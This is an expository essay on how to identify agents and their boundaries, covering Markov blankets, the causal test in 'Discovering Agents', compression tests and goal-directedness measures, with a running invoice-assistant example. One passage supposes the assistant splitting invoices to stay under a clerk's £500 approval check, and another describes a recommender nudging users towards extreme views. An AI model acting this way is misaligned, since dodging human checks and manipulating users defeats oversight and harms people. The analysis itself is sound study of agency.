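Sprevak shows that a boundary can be real even though finding it requires choices. A bank investigating a fraud might draw the boundary around the whole firm, while an engineer fixing a bug might draw it around the model and its scaffold, and both could be describing real structure. But if they disagreed about whether the clerk belongs to the agent, a blanket calculation could not settle the question, because each would have answered it before starting. Bruineberg and colleagues make this point in their response, arguing that a method does not define a boundary that its user had to select in advance. The calculation can still test a proposed boundary, however. When the auditor proposed that the tool reading was the model's whole sensory surface, the calculation showed that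 something else was also reaching the model.

### Why a snapshot is not enough

Friston's 2013 argument relied on two conditions. The first restricts which kinds of state may directly affect which others. The second requires the inside and the outside to be independent given the blanket's state at a single moment. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) showed that neither condition implies the other. They add that such problems do not conclusively rule out the general ideas behind the free energy principle.

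A simple case shows that one condition can hold without the other. Suppose a web page displays a new random four-digit code every day. Each night the invoice assistant copies the day's code into its memory file, replacing the old one, and the timber supplier copies it into a ledger. Neither can change the page, and they never communicate. With the page as the blanket, the file as internal and the ledger as external, the condition on influence holds, because the file and the ledger affect neither each other nor the page.

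The condition on information fails. During Tuesday, the file and the ledger both contain Monday's code, while the page shows Tuesday's. Someone who knows only what is on the page can still read Monday's code in the file and so learn exactly what is in the ledger. There are 10,000 possible codes, so the file and the ledger share log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits, that the page does not account for:

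$$I(\text{File}; \text{Ledger} \mid \text{Page today}) \approx 13.3, \qquad I(\text{File}; \text{Ledger} \mid \text{Page today, Page yesterday}) = 0$$

Virgo, Rosas and Biehl's commentary gives a similar example, in which someone memorises a phone number and puts the paper it was written on in a box. If the blanket's present state separated inside from outside, the two could share no more information than the blanket contains at that moment. Anyone who remembered something no longer in view would break this rule. Virgo and colleagues suggest using the whole history of the sensory and active states instead. What a person knows about the world is limited much more by everything they have ever sensed than by what they can sense now.

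Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2021), in *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle*, responded by narrowing the principle. They accept that the two conditions are generally independent and that early formulations left out a restriction, which made much of the criticism "completely understandable". The principle, they now say, covers only blankets that arise from sparse coupling, where no state is subject to the influence of all the others. Their analysis uses this equation:

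$$J = (Q - \Gamma)H$$

*J* records which states directly influence which. *H* records which pairs of states remain dependent once all the others are known. *Γ* is the strength of the random disturbances, and *Q* describes the part of the motion that circulates without moving towards more probable states. If nothing circulates, *Q* is zero, and a missing influence in *J* implies a missing dependence in *H*. With circulation, two states can be dependent even if neither directly influences the other. The terms in *Q* that link internal and active states to sensory and external ones are therefore set to zero. Active states are also required to be independent of external states, and sensory states of internal states, given the remaining states.

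The repair works, but in the simple linear case it rules out strictly one-way influence between the two groups. If the sensory and external states affect the internal and active states at all, the internal and active states must affect them in return. An assistant whose only input was a price list it could not edit would break this rule. Bruineberg and colleagues doubt that a condition this specific can describe realistic agents. They also note that a blanket defined at a single moment in a stable system leaves no room for memory.

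Biehl and Pollock also pointed out that nothing limits the gap between the estimate an observer reads into the internal states and the best estimate possible given the blanket. Friston and colleagues reply that the mathematics only requires that the gap never be negative. That is true, but it means the internal states of a thing with a blanket may track the outside world very badly.

Later work considers a thing's history rather than its state at a single moment. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) restates the free energy principle in terms of the paths a thing takes over time, and Sandved-Smith and Da Costa's version of the blanket also conditions on histories. This allows for memory, but testing such a blanket requires a full record of what crossed it. That record is easier to get for software than for cells, because a scaffold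 can log every prompt and request.

### An agent that chooses its path

Histories do not help with an agent that moves. In *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (2023), Abram Demski gives an argument that he credits to Sam Eisenstat. Both work on the mathematical foundations of agency.

Suppose a warehouse robot turns into the left aisle if it hears a noise there and into the right aisle otherwise. A physical model of the warehouse has one variable for the contents of each aisle at each moment. No fixed set of these variables always contains all of the robot and nothing else. A set that includes only the left aisle at noon misses the robot on days when it went right. A set that includes both aisles always contains some space that isn't part of the robot, and a set that includes neither never contains the robot at noon.

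A Markov blanket is a property of the whole probability distribution, which covers both routes the robot could take, so we can't wait to see which one it takes before drawing the boundary. A fixed set of variables works for something that stays put or follows a timetable, but not for anything whose path depends on what it senses, which includes nearly everything we would call an agent.

One could avoid the problem by giving the model a single variable for the robot's state, wherever the robot is. Demski objects that whoever builds such a model has already found the agent and no longer needs a blanket to find it.

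John Wentworth replied that the variables need not stand for places. They can be functions of the physical state, defined by the role they play, such as "the sound at the robot's microphone at noon". A blanket made of these variables can follow the robot down either aisle. This answers Eisenstat's argument, which depends on each variable belonging to a fixed place.

If we define the variables by their roles, we can no longer simply read the boundary as a set of inputs and outputs. The sound at the microphone depends on the noise in both aisles and on where the robot is, and the robot's position depends on what it decided earlier. So the supposed input already depends partly on the robot's earlier output. Two role-defined variables may also be related by definition, without either causing the other. Friston sorts blanket states into sensory and active ones by the direction of influence, which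 requires arrows that represent causes. A blanket of role-defined variables may therefore screen the robot off from the warehouse without showing what goes in and what comes out.

### Leaks and moving labels

Andrew Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, keeps the inputs and outputs and gives up the demand for perfect separation. His boundaries are directed: one part carries influence inwards and another carries it outwards. They are also approximate, because information leaks through every real membrane, fence or firewall. Critch measures the leaks from one time step to the next. In the notation used for Friston's four kinds of state:

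$$\text{leak in} = I(\mu_{t+1}, a_{t+1};\ \eta_t \mid \mu_t, a_t, s_t)$$
$$\text{leak out} = I(\eta_{t+1}, s_{t+1};\ \mu_t \mid \eta_t, s_t, a_t)$$

The inward leak is the information that the outside world at one moment gives about the next state of the inside, beyond what the inside and its boundary already give. The outward leak is the same quantity with inside and outside swapped. Both are zero for a perfect boundary.

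This handles memory better than the snapshot did. In the daily code example, the file's next entry comes entirely from the page, so the ledger adds nothing to a prediction of it and the leak is zero. The 13.3 bits that the file and the ledger share do not count, because they came in through the boundary.

Now suppose that in one hour out of ten an engineer bypasses the mailbox and types the answer to a yes-or-no question about the outside world straight into the memory file. If both answers are equally likely and nothing else in the system predicts them, the inward leak averages 0.1 bits an hour. An operator could accept any boundary whose leak stays below a set limit, but the number of bits doesn't measure how important the information is. The answer to "Has the supplier changed banks?" is one bit, and it could redirect every later payment.

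Critch's measure still requires someone to propose a division. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, try to find the division from data. Their algorithm receives measurements of many small elements over time. It provisionally labels each element as currently inside an object, on its boundary or in its surroundings, estimates laws of motion that fit those labels, and then revises the labels. Because an element's label can change over time, an object can move through a fixed medium or exchange matter with its surroundings.

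Beck and Ramstead report that the algorithm correctly labelled the parts of a Newton's cradle (the desk toy with swinging steel balls), a burning fuse and a simulated cell, among other examples. The fuse is closest to Eisenstat's argument, since the flame is made of different material at every moment. It shows that labels can follow a moving object. But a flame has to follow its fuse, whereas the robot picks an aisle according to what it hears, so the harder case remains untested. The labels also still depend on grain, because the analyst chooses which small elements to measure. And neither a flame nor a Newton's cradle is an agent, so a further test would be needed to tell which of the objects found are agents.

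### Software that changes machines and starts sub-agents

Suppose the building firm moves its invoice assistant to a cloud service. The assistant runs on whichever of two servers is less busy, and it starts three extra sub-agents on any day when more than fifty invoices arrive. Where it runs and how many parts it has depend on outside inputs, as the robot's path did. A boundary around one server would enclose other customers' programs and would often miss the assistant entirely. An operator who relied on that boundary in an emergency might switch off the server and find payments still going out.

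Wentworth's approach suggests defining the assistant by its role, as every process that its scaffold started plus every process that those processes started. This definition still applies when the assistant moves from one machine to another. But it awkwardly includes a sub-agent that a fraudster's email has turned to other purposes, and it excludes another company's model that the assistant consults before every payment, even if the assistant always follows that model's recommendation.

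Measuring leaks would show this difference between ancestry and influence. If the sub-agents write freely to the main model's memory file, a boundary around the main model alone leaks heavily, unless the auditor counts the file as one of the model's inputs. Such leakage favours a single boundary around the whole group. If the sub-agents only exchange short logged messages, each can have its own tight boundary, and so can the group. An auditor could then choose whichever boundary suited the purpose, as Sprevak would expect.

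Copying raises a problem that Eisenstat's robot example did not. Suppose the assistant starts a full copy of itself on the second server, with the same model, instructions and memory file, and each then handles half the invoices. Both fit the description of yesterday's assistant equally well. Moving labels could follow both copies, but they would not determine whether the original agent had become two agents or was still one agent, now in two places. The answer matters if one copy makes a fraudulent payment and the operator has to decide whether to stop the other.

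### The rock

Even a perfect boundary would not be enough to pick out an agent. A rock's surface separates its interior from the weather, and nobody thinks a rock has goals. Friston and colleagues accept that the free energy principle applies to anything that settles into the right kind of long-run pattern, and they note that a blanket may have no active states. One could therefore require active states. This would exclude the rock, because the weather acts directly on its whole surface, leaving no part of it to count as active.

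That requirement still includes too many systems. Bruineberg and colleagues cite an analysis showing that the Watt governor, a set of spinning weights that regulates the speed of a steam engine, can also be described as minimising free energy. Seth and colleagues suggest that the governor *is* a model of its surroundings from an observer's point of view, but doesn't *have* one that it uses. They would credit a system with having a model only if that hypothesis led to new, testable predictions. This standard is useful, but it no longer relies on the Markov blanket.

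Another reply is that an agent must maintain its own boundary, as skin does when it heals after a cut and a chipped rock does not. Several commentators on Bruineberg and colleagues hold views of this kind, which are close to Barandiaran and colleagues' claim that a genuine agent marks itself off from its surroundings. Kathryn Nave, for example, argues that the free energy principle misconceives organisms because it ignores metabolism, through which a living body continually rebuilds the structure that keeps it going.

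This reply probably doesn't cover AI systems that people maintain. The operator pays for the invoice assistant's servers, and engineers fix its software. On a strict reading, the assistant doesn't maintain itself and so, like the rock, isn't an agent, however well it handles invoices. We could widen the boundary to include the operator and the engineers, and the larger system would then maintain itself. But that would make the firm the agent and the assistant only a part of it, so the goals we attributed would be the firm's.

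A looser reading would count partial self-maintenance, but this is too common in software to separate agents from everything else. The looser reading allows for dependence on others, which shouldn't disqualify a system altogether, since a patient on a ventilator is still an agent. It would count a scaffold's ability to restart a crashed process or restore a damaged memory file from a backup. But an ordinary web server can also restart itself and restore its files, and few people would call it an agent for that reason.

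Maintenance also seems to be the wrong test for goal attribution. We could predict Thursday's payment by saying the assistant wanted to pay the timber supplier, and the prediction did not depend on who repaired the software. If the operator neglected the server for a month, we would learn whether the assistant could keep itself running, but not what it was trying to do with the firm's money.

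## Finding agents by changing what their actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, the rule by which it chooses its actions, if its actions affected the world differently. For example, a diver on a cliff would not jump if she learned that the sea had been drained, but a person who had slipped would fall anyway. The definition does not involve Markov blankets or self-repair.

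The idea comes from Dennett, who described agents as moved by reasons. A firm sets a price because it expects that price to earn the most profit, so it would change the price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe is also very good at producing an outcome, but it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

### The mouse on the ice

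The main example in *Discovering Agents* is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right (*D*). The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it chose with probability *p* and otherwise slips to the other side. *X* is where it ends up. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* and otherwise on the left, and *U* is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if not.

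$$D \to X \to U$$

Let *p* be 0.75 and *q* be 0.9. A mouse that chooses right gets the cheese if it arrives on the right and the cheese is there, or if it slips to the left and the cheese is there instead.

$$P(\text{cheese} \mid \text{right}) = 0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$
$$P(\text{cheese} \mid \text{left}) = 0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.75 \times 0.1 = 0.30$$

Moving the cheese or reversing the effect of the ice swaps these figures, and doing both swaps them back:

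| *p* | *q* | Right succeeds | Left succeeds | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |

Under the conditions in the first row, a clockwork mouse built to run right would do as well as a real one, and nobody could tell them apart by watching. If *q* falls to 0.1 and the real mouse has a chance to learn this, it will switch to running left, while the clockwork mouse will keep running right.

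The test works only if the mouse has a chance to learn about the change. If an experimenter secretly moves the cheese for a single run, even a very clever mouse will go the wrong way. Kenton and colleagues therefore imagine putting the mouse on the ice repeatedly, with the same change in place every time, and recording its choices only once its behaviour has settled.

### Rules as variables

An ordinary causal graph has variables for what happens in a run, such as *D*, *X* and *U*. Kenton and colleagues give each of these a second variable, called its mechanism, which determines how the original variable depends on its parents. The mechanism of *X*, written *X̃*, is the slip probability. *Ũ* is the probability that the cheese is on the right, and *D̃* is the mouse's policy. Moving the mouse to the left square by hand changes *X* in one run, whereas laying new ice changes *X̃* for every run.

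Causal modelling usually assumes that mechanisms do not respond to one another. For instance, countries differ in how high their mountains are, but the physical law that makes high places cold is the same everywhere. Agents break this assumption. The mouse's policy depends on the ice and on the cheese, so arrows run from *X̃* and *Ũ* to *D̃*. These arrows run in the opposite direction to *D* → *X* → *U* because the mouse considers what comes later when it chooses.

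The mouse responds to the ice only because its position affects whether it eats, so these two arrows do not yet show what it is after. To tell ends from means, Kenton and colleagues use a "structural mechanism intervention", a lasting change after which a variable no longer depends on its parents. Suppose the experimenter starts tossing a coin to decide whether to give the mouse cheese, wherever it ends up, and the mouse learns this. It no longer has any reason to adjust to the ice, so the arrow from *X̃* to *D̃* disappears.

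They call an arrow from one mechanism to another "terminal" if it passes two tests. For an arrow from *W̃* to *Ṽ*:

1. *Ṽ* still responds to *W̃* after the experimenter has stopped *W* from affecting anything else. This suggests that *W* matters for its own sake.
2. *Ṽ* no longer responds to *W̃* once the experimenter has stopped *V* from affecting anything. This suggests that *V* responds because of what it can bring about.

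The arrow from *Ũ* to *D̃* passes both tests. Getting the cheese has no further effects in this graph, so there is nothing to cut for the first test. In the second test, the experimenter puts the mouse on a random side regardless of what it chooses, so the location of the cheese gives the mouse no reason to prefer either choice.

The second test rules out things that track the world without trying to change it. If a weather office refits its forecasting model to new data every month, the model will respond to changes in the climate, but it would do so even if nobody read the forecasts.

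### From experiments to a count of agents

The paper's first algorithm draws the graph. For every ordered pair of variables, including the mechanisms, it holds all the others fixed, changes the first, and draws an arrow from the first to the second if the second changes. It then applies the two cutting tests to each arrow between mechanisms and marks the terminal ones.

The second algorithm finds the agents. If a terminal arrow leads into a variable's mechanism, that variable is a decision. If a terminal arrow leads out of the mechanism, the variable is a utility, meaning something an agent is trying to bring about. Every other variable is a chance variable. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows, directly or through a chain, belong to the same agent, so the number of such groups is the number of agents.

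The mouse's graph has one group, containing *D* and *U*. Now add a cat that chooses where to wait and wants to catch the mouse. Its choice and its chance of a meal form a second group. The mouse's policy may well respond to the cat's, but that arrow is not terminal, because the mouse would ignore the cat if the cat's choices had no effect on anything. (A third algorithm runs in the other direction, from a diagram of agents to the graph of mechanisms that one should expect to find.)

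Kenton and colleagues prove that the first two algorithms recover the correct diagram under five assumptions. The first, and most restrictive, is that each connected group of decisions and the utilities they affect belongs to exactly one agent and contains at least one decision and one utility. The second is that agents respond optimally to every change, which implies that they know about it. The third is that an agent facing several equally good policies always picks the same one. The fourth is that terminal arrows lead only into the mechanisms of decisions. The fifth is that the experimenter can make any variable depend on its parents in any way.

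The proof that the procedure never labels anything else a decision follows almost immediately from the fourth assumption. So the theorem shows that the procedure finds agents if agents are the only things that adapt in this way, but it cannot show that they are. Without the full set of assumptions, the procedure can still detect a decision if the graph includes something the decision is for and the agent can respond to changes that matter to it, but it may also produce false positives.

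### Recommenders, critics and overrides

The paper's examples show how the method can correct a safety analysis. A content recommender may get more clicks by nudging people towards extreme views, which makes them easier to predict. Everitt and others had earlier proposed rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of each user's original opinions. Their diagram suggested that the recommender would then have no incentive to change anyone's mind.

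Kenton and colleagues consider what would happen if people reacted differently to recommendations. If developers had fitted the user model to past clicks, its predictions would change, and so would the recommender's policy. A chain of arrows would run from how people's opinions shift to what the recommender shows them, a sign that the recommender is influencing those opinions in a goal-directed way. The proposal may be safe if the predictions come from somewhere else, but the original diagram looks the same in both cases.

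Another example is the actor-critic design, common in systems that learn from rewards. A "critic" estimates how much reward each action would bring, and an "actor" uses those estimates to choose an action. The procedure finds two agents. The critic aims at accurate estimates, so its policy responds to a change in what actions do to the world. The actor aims only at whatever the critic rates highly, so its policy responds to that change only if the critic's does. An analyst who treated the actor as a passive component would wrongly conclude that the system was not trying to influence the world, even though the actor and critic together steer towards reward. A diagram with fewer variables shows a single agent that pursues reward, which Kenton and colleagues also accept as accurate.

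In a third case, a person can override an agent's decisions. The best policy generally depends on how the override works, so there is an arrow from the override's mechanism to the agent's policy. The clerk's approval is one such override. If the invoice assistant's model learned that the clerk now queries every payment above £500, it might start splitting invoices into smaller sums. The operator would want to know about this in advance, but a log of earlier payments wouldn't show it.

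The procedure also returns no agents when a system has none, as in a simple chain where one event causes a second, which causes a third.

Two further cases violate the first assumption, and the procedure gives the wrong answer in both. One is an "assistance game", in which a robot helps a person whose preferences it has to infer from what the person does. Both have the same utility, so terminal arrows connect all of their decisions to it and the procedure counts them as a single agent. Kenton and colleagues treat this as an error and hope to correct it, perhaps with a rule about what each party can remember. Describing the pair as one agent may work well for predicting what they will do, but it is useless for deciding whom to retrain or discipline. A legal scheme that counted AI systems by their goals would have the same problem.

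The other failure occurs when an agent's choices help it only through its reputation. At a restaurant where customers pay before they eat, tonight's cooking can't change tonight's income, but a cook with a policy of cooking badly will lose customers and earn less. The procedure looks for decisions that affect utilities within a run, so it labels both the cooking and the income as chance variables and doesn't identify the cook as an agent.

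### Agency inherited from a maker

Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still turn it on whenever the room is cold, making the room colder. By this test the thermostat is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the heater, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat as an agent only together with the process that created it. They say the same of most policies learned by trial and error from rewards. Retraining in a changed world would produce a different policy, but the finished policy would not change.

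Biological examples raise the same issue. In the comments on zac_kenton's 2022 forum post *Discovering Agents*, which announced the paper, Ryan Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. Tom Everitt, a co-author, replied that people would have different reflexes if they had evolved differently, and traced the reflex to "an agentic decision by evolution". He contrasted such cases with "proper agents", which can adapt without being remade.

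This explains why people find it natural to say that a thermostat is trying to keep a room warm. But it also makes it very easy for something to count as an agent. If a plumber chose the rock to fit the pipe, the rock and the plumber together would pass the test, because the plumber would have chosen a bigger rock for a wider pipe. The inherited goal is also an unreliable guide to what the frozen part will do. Once someone has rewired the heater, "it is trying to keep the room warm" predicts the opposite of what happens. A trained AI policy could go wrong in the same way under conditions its developers did not expect.

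### Models that adapt within a conversation

Language models don't fit neatly on either side of this line. A deployed model's weights are usually fixed, like a thermostat's wiring, but if the model is told in its prompt that a tool has changed, it can use the tool differently in its next message.

An example in *Discovering Agents* suggests that a notice about the tool can change the model's policy, although one could also define the policy as the whole function from prompts to outputs and treat the notice as just another input, like a lower temperature reading. The example is a bandit algorithm, a program that repeatedly picks one of several options, such as slot machines, and receives a payout. Its code stays the same, but its record of past payouts changes and affects what it picks next. Kenton and colleagues start from a graph of two rounds, remove the first round's choice and payout,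 and merge each mechanism with its later version. This leaves an arrow from the payout mechanism to the program's policy, so the program counts as an agent.

The same steps would work for a language model that reads a log of its own results. The model can therefore count as an agent even if its weights are frozen, as long as the log or the prompt is inside the boundary. A thermostat is different because no message or record would make it respond correctly to a reversed heater.

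Systems can also be more or less adaptable. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues use Dennett's ranking of agents by whether they adapt through evolution, experience, planning or learning from others. They place language models at the highest level because people can teach them things in a prompt and they learned so much from human writing in training. They also suggest measuring how quickly a system adapts. The invoice assistant might respond to a new instruction within seconds, while a change that required retraining could take weeks and would involve its developer.

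Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the closest equivalent of the mouse experiment on a real language model in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a small model with public weights, move through mazes drawn in text. In one maze, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the model collected the key it needed in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model collected it in only 17% of runs.

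So the model mostly stopped doing something that no longer helped. But the key still had some attraction, since 75% of the moves that took the model off the best route were towards it. In another maze, with two equally short routes, the model collected a useless key from one of them in 67% of runs. This could reflect a weak preference for keys or a habit learned from text in which keys are usually useful. Cutting tests like those for terminal arrows might help distinguish the two, but Arghal and colleagues designed these mazes to study distraction and subgoals, not to apply the causal definition.

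Their other tests help show whether the model had only memorised a pattern of moves. They rotated and reflected the mazes and swapped the start with the goal, and found no statistically significant change in performance. A model that had only learned to head for one corner would have done much worse.

Some theory also addresses what an agent needs to adapt well. Richens and Everitt's *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) includes an algorithm that infers causal facts about an environment from an optimal policy's choices. It mixes two interventions in varying proportions and finds the proportion at which the policy switches to another action. If these switches reveal how the environment works, the policy must contain that information. *Counterfactual reasoning* (2025) found that language models can infer the consequences of hypothetical changes from examples in their input, without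 changes to their weights, though only in an artificial task about fitting straight lines to data.

### Changing the payment tool

We can run the same test on the invoice assistant. Suppose the bank changes the payment tool so that it reads amounts in pence instead of pounds. The operator adds a notice to the model's prompt, emails the programmer who wrote the scaffold and sends a memo to the clerk. Then an invoice for £940 arrives.

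If the model requests a payment of 94,000, it has adapted. The scaffold's code is unchanged and still blocks any number above 1,000, so it now stops every payment of more than £10. The programmer reads the email and raises the limit to 100,000. So the limit, like the thermostat, has a goal only in combination with its author.

The clerk's response may be harder to interpret. A clerk who checks amounts will now expect figures a hundred times larger and will query a request for 940, but one who approves anything with a familiar name on it will carry on as before. This suggests only that the second clerk's approvals do not aim at correct payments, and the clerk may still be an agent, unlike a rock.

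To find out what they do aim at, the experimenter has to change something else. Suppose approved items stay in the clerk's queue until the evening, and the clerk responds by putting off the approvals. The clerk's policy evidently depends on how approvals affect the queue. Now suppose the firm also fixes everyone's leaving time, so a full queue no longer keeps anyone late. If the clerk stops caring about the queue, then clearing it was only a way to get home, as the mouse's position was only a way to get cheese.

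In that case the procedure would find at least two agents in the composite system, one whose decisions aim at paying suppliers correctly and a clerk who wants to leave on time. If the clerk cared only about correct payments, the procedure would find one agent containing both clerk and model, because of the problem with shared goals.

The method can also test whether the assistant had the goal of enriching the fraudster. Suppose the bank had frozen the fraudster's account and begun returning any money sent to it, and everyone knew this. A system with that goal would look for another of the fraudster's accounts, but the invoice assistant would presumably look for the timber supplier's. Its payment served the fraudster as the rock's size serves anyone who wants a dry pipe. The fraudster, by contrast, would try something other than an email if the firm began to confirm new bank details by telephone.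 So the goal of enriching the fraudster belongs to the fraudster alone, even though the assistant took the decisive step.

The result of this test depends on whether the model receives news of the change, and it receives only what the scaffold puts in its prompt. If the scaffold leaves out the notice that amounts are now in pence, the model will request 940, the supplier will get £9.40, and the model will look like a mechanism that can't adapt. But if the supplier complains, the scaffold saves the complaint in the memory file, and the model corrects its next request, then the model and the file together have adapted to a change that nobody announced to the model. An experimenter who tested the model alone, or who stopped after one payment, would have missed this adaptation.

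### Compression and the rock

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, had proposed a test that needs no interventions. They compare two ways of describing a system's behaviour. A "device" description says how the system reacts to each input, and an "agent" description says what it is trying to achieve. Whichever gives the observed behaviour a higher probability is the better description. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives:

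$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{agent})}{P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{agent}) + P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{device})}$$

This amounts to a test of compression, because a description that makes the behaviour more probable also allows a shorter record of it. A falling stone is a device, because we can predict its path from Newton's laws without assuming a goal. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "heat when cold" and the goal "keep the room warm" are about equally simple.

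Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moved around a grid containing four coloured balloons. The device descriptions had the triangle react to its last move and whatever was in front of it, while the agent descriptions had it head for one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device description was better by a factor of more than 200 million. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description was better by a factor of about 940. The agent description was better even when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because few simple reactions would have got it there at all. When the triangle set off towards one balloon and then went to another, the device description was better unless the agent description allowed the target to change, in which case the agent description was much better.

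Kenton and colleagues make two objections. First, the test fails for very simple behaviour. The mouse makes a single choice between left and right, and no description in terms of cheese could be shorter than the word "right". Second, the test uses only a system's actual behaviour, so it may wrongly classify something accidentally optimal, like the rock in the pipe, as an agent.

The first objection is sound, but the rock is a poor example for the second. The rock only stays where it is, and "it stays put" is at least as short as "it wants to block the pipe", so the compression test would probably class it as a device. The test could go wrong only on something whose complicated behaviour was optimal by accident. This is extremely rare, because complicated behaviour that serves a goal nearly always comes from evolution, design or training.

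The two tests give different results for systems with such a history. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, contained a network that chose good moves without looking ahead. Orseau and colleagues observe that a mechanical description of this network would be mostly a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short, so their test strongly favours calling it an agent. Under the causal definition, the frozen network is not an agent on its own, because it would keep playing for more territory even if the match organisers announced that the player with less would now win.

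Which test is more useful depends on what one needs to predict. The compression test is enough for betting on an ordinary game of Go. But an operator who is about to change a payment tool needs to know whether the assistant will adapt to the new tool, and a record of past behaviour is not enough to determine that.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, combine parts of both approaches. They use a causal graph, but give a score instead of a yes or no. The score is higher the better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal, compared with assuming that it chooses at random. Consider a mouse that sees where the cheese is and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best such prediction gives each choice its true probability, so the score is

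$$1 + 0.8 \log_2 0.8 + 0.2 \log_2 0.2 \approx 0.28 \text{ bits}$$

A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 1 bit, and so would one that always ran away from it, because its choices are just as far from random.

One reason to prefer this measure is that the earlier method depends on which variables the analyst labels as mechanisms. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the algorithm in *Discovering Agents* finds an agent in a diagram of a mouse and cheese if the diagram includes mechanism variables, but finds none if the same situation is drawn without them. Their score avoids this problem, but it shares the compression test's weakness of measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour under current conditions. They suggest that interventions might be needed to separate true goals from ones that merely happen to fit.

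### Obstacles to testing real systems

Carey's main objection to *Discovering Agents* was similar. In a real system, somebody has to decide what counts as a policy before the procedure can start, and Carey doubted that any choice is objectively right. Everitt replied that the bandit example shows how to derive the division from repeated play. This is a good answer for a system that does the same job many times, such as paying invoices, but it is less helpful for an agent that carries out a single long project.

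Language models pose a further difficulty because it is unclear what their actions are. A mouse goes left or right, but the actions of a language model agent are often implicit in the text it produces, as Pona, Kazemi and colleagues note in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025). For example, "Please pay £940" and "Send nine hundred and forty pounds" are different strings that make the same request. The paper proposes reasoning about high-level features of the output instead of individual words. An experimenter would have to choose those features before checking whether the policy had changed.

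A failure to adapt is also ambiguous. The correctness theorem assumes that agents respond optimally, and real models often don't. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully models used their abilities. They first tested each model on the parts of a task, such as estimating a block's height from noisy measurements, and calculated how well it should do on the whole. They then compared this with its actual result:

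$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{result at full ability} - \text{random result}}$$

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random towers average 15 cm, and the model would average 18 cm if it used its full ability. It actually averages 17 cm, so it scores 2/3. Most of the models tested, all from spring 2025 or earlier, scored below 1 on some tasks, often because they took too few measurements. Today's models are far more capable, but the distinction still matters for the causal test. A model that kept requesting 940 after the switch to pence might either have no goal of paying suppliers or have the goal and be careless.

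Finally, the procedure can require a lot of computation. In the forum discussion, zac_kenton estimated that the work grows with the square of the number of variables, because the procedure compares them in pairs. In the worst case, it must also repeat each comparison for every combination of the other variables' values. Ten yes-or-no variables make 90 ordered pairs, each compared under 256 combinations of the other eight variables' values, for a total of about 23,000 comparisons. Merging variables would reduce the work. Kenton expected that merging would rarely hide an agent's presence, but it can change how many agents the procedure finds and which variables it treats as their goals.

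Such experiments are much easier with software than with mice. The building firm could connect a copy of its invoice assistant to a dummy bank and rerun the same week thousands of times with different payment tools. It could not do that with the clerk, so it would have to simulate the clerk's approvals or test the real person slowly.

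## How the choice of boundary changes the goal attributed

Kenton and colleagues accept that their procedure finds agents only relative to a "frame", the analyst's choice of variables. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel and colleagues extend this to all four conditions of agency, arguing that each requires a choice that the system itself does not settle. They call the four choices together a reference frame.

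### The four claims

We first have to choose where the agent ends. A game-playing program might pass the screen image through many layers of a neural network before it picks a move. We could count the whole network and its random number generator as the agent, or we could count only the last few layers and treat the earlier ones as part of the world that provides their input.

Second, to say whether a system is the source of its action, we have to choose which causes to consider. When a wrecking ball hits a wall, we could call the wall's fall its action, but the energy came from the ball and its operator. A causal graph that leaves out the ball and operator cannot show this. Likewise, if a graph of the invoice assistant has variables for emails and payments but none for the model's request, it cannot represent a decision by the model.

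The third claim is that we can describe any system with outputs as if it had a goal. A broken thermostat that always outputs 20° could have the goal of setting the room to 20°, and a rock could have the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock. To dismiss such goals as meaningless, we need a further principle, such as Dennett's test of usefulness.

Finally, we have to choose what counts as adapting. A rule that always gives the same action for the same input adapts if it only has to vary its action with the input, but not if the rule itself has to change. Abel and colleagues quote the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something.

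These arguments show that someone has to make choices before calling a system an agent. Abel and colleagues make the stronger claim that these choices are "arbitrary", but they weaken it by suggesting that we might select frames by how well they predict or explain. By that standard, some choices are plainly worse than others. For example, if the rock wanted to convince observers, we would expect it to behave differently when nobody is looking, but it behaves the same way.

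Choosing a boundary for its predictive value still leaves some freedom, because a bank and an engineer may want to predict different things. But once we decide what to predict, evidence can show that one boundary gives better predictions than another.

### Jiang's result

*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) shows how much can depend on the boundary even when the system stays the same. The paper is about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Programs that learn Atari games commonly shrink each screen image before a neural network processes it. We can treat the shrinking as part of the program or as part of the game. The program makes the same moves either way, but its "state", the information its decisions may depend on, is the full image if the shrinking is part of the program and the shrunken image if it is part of the game.

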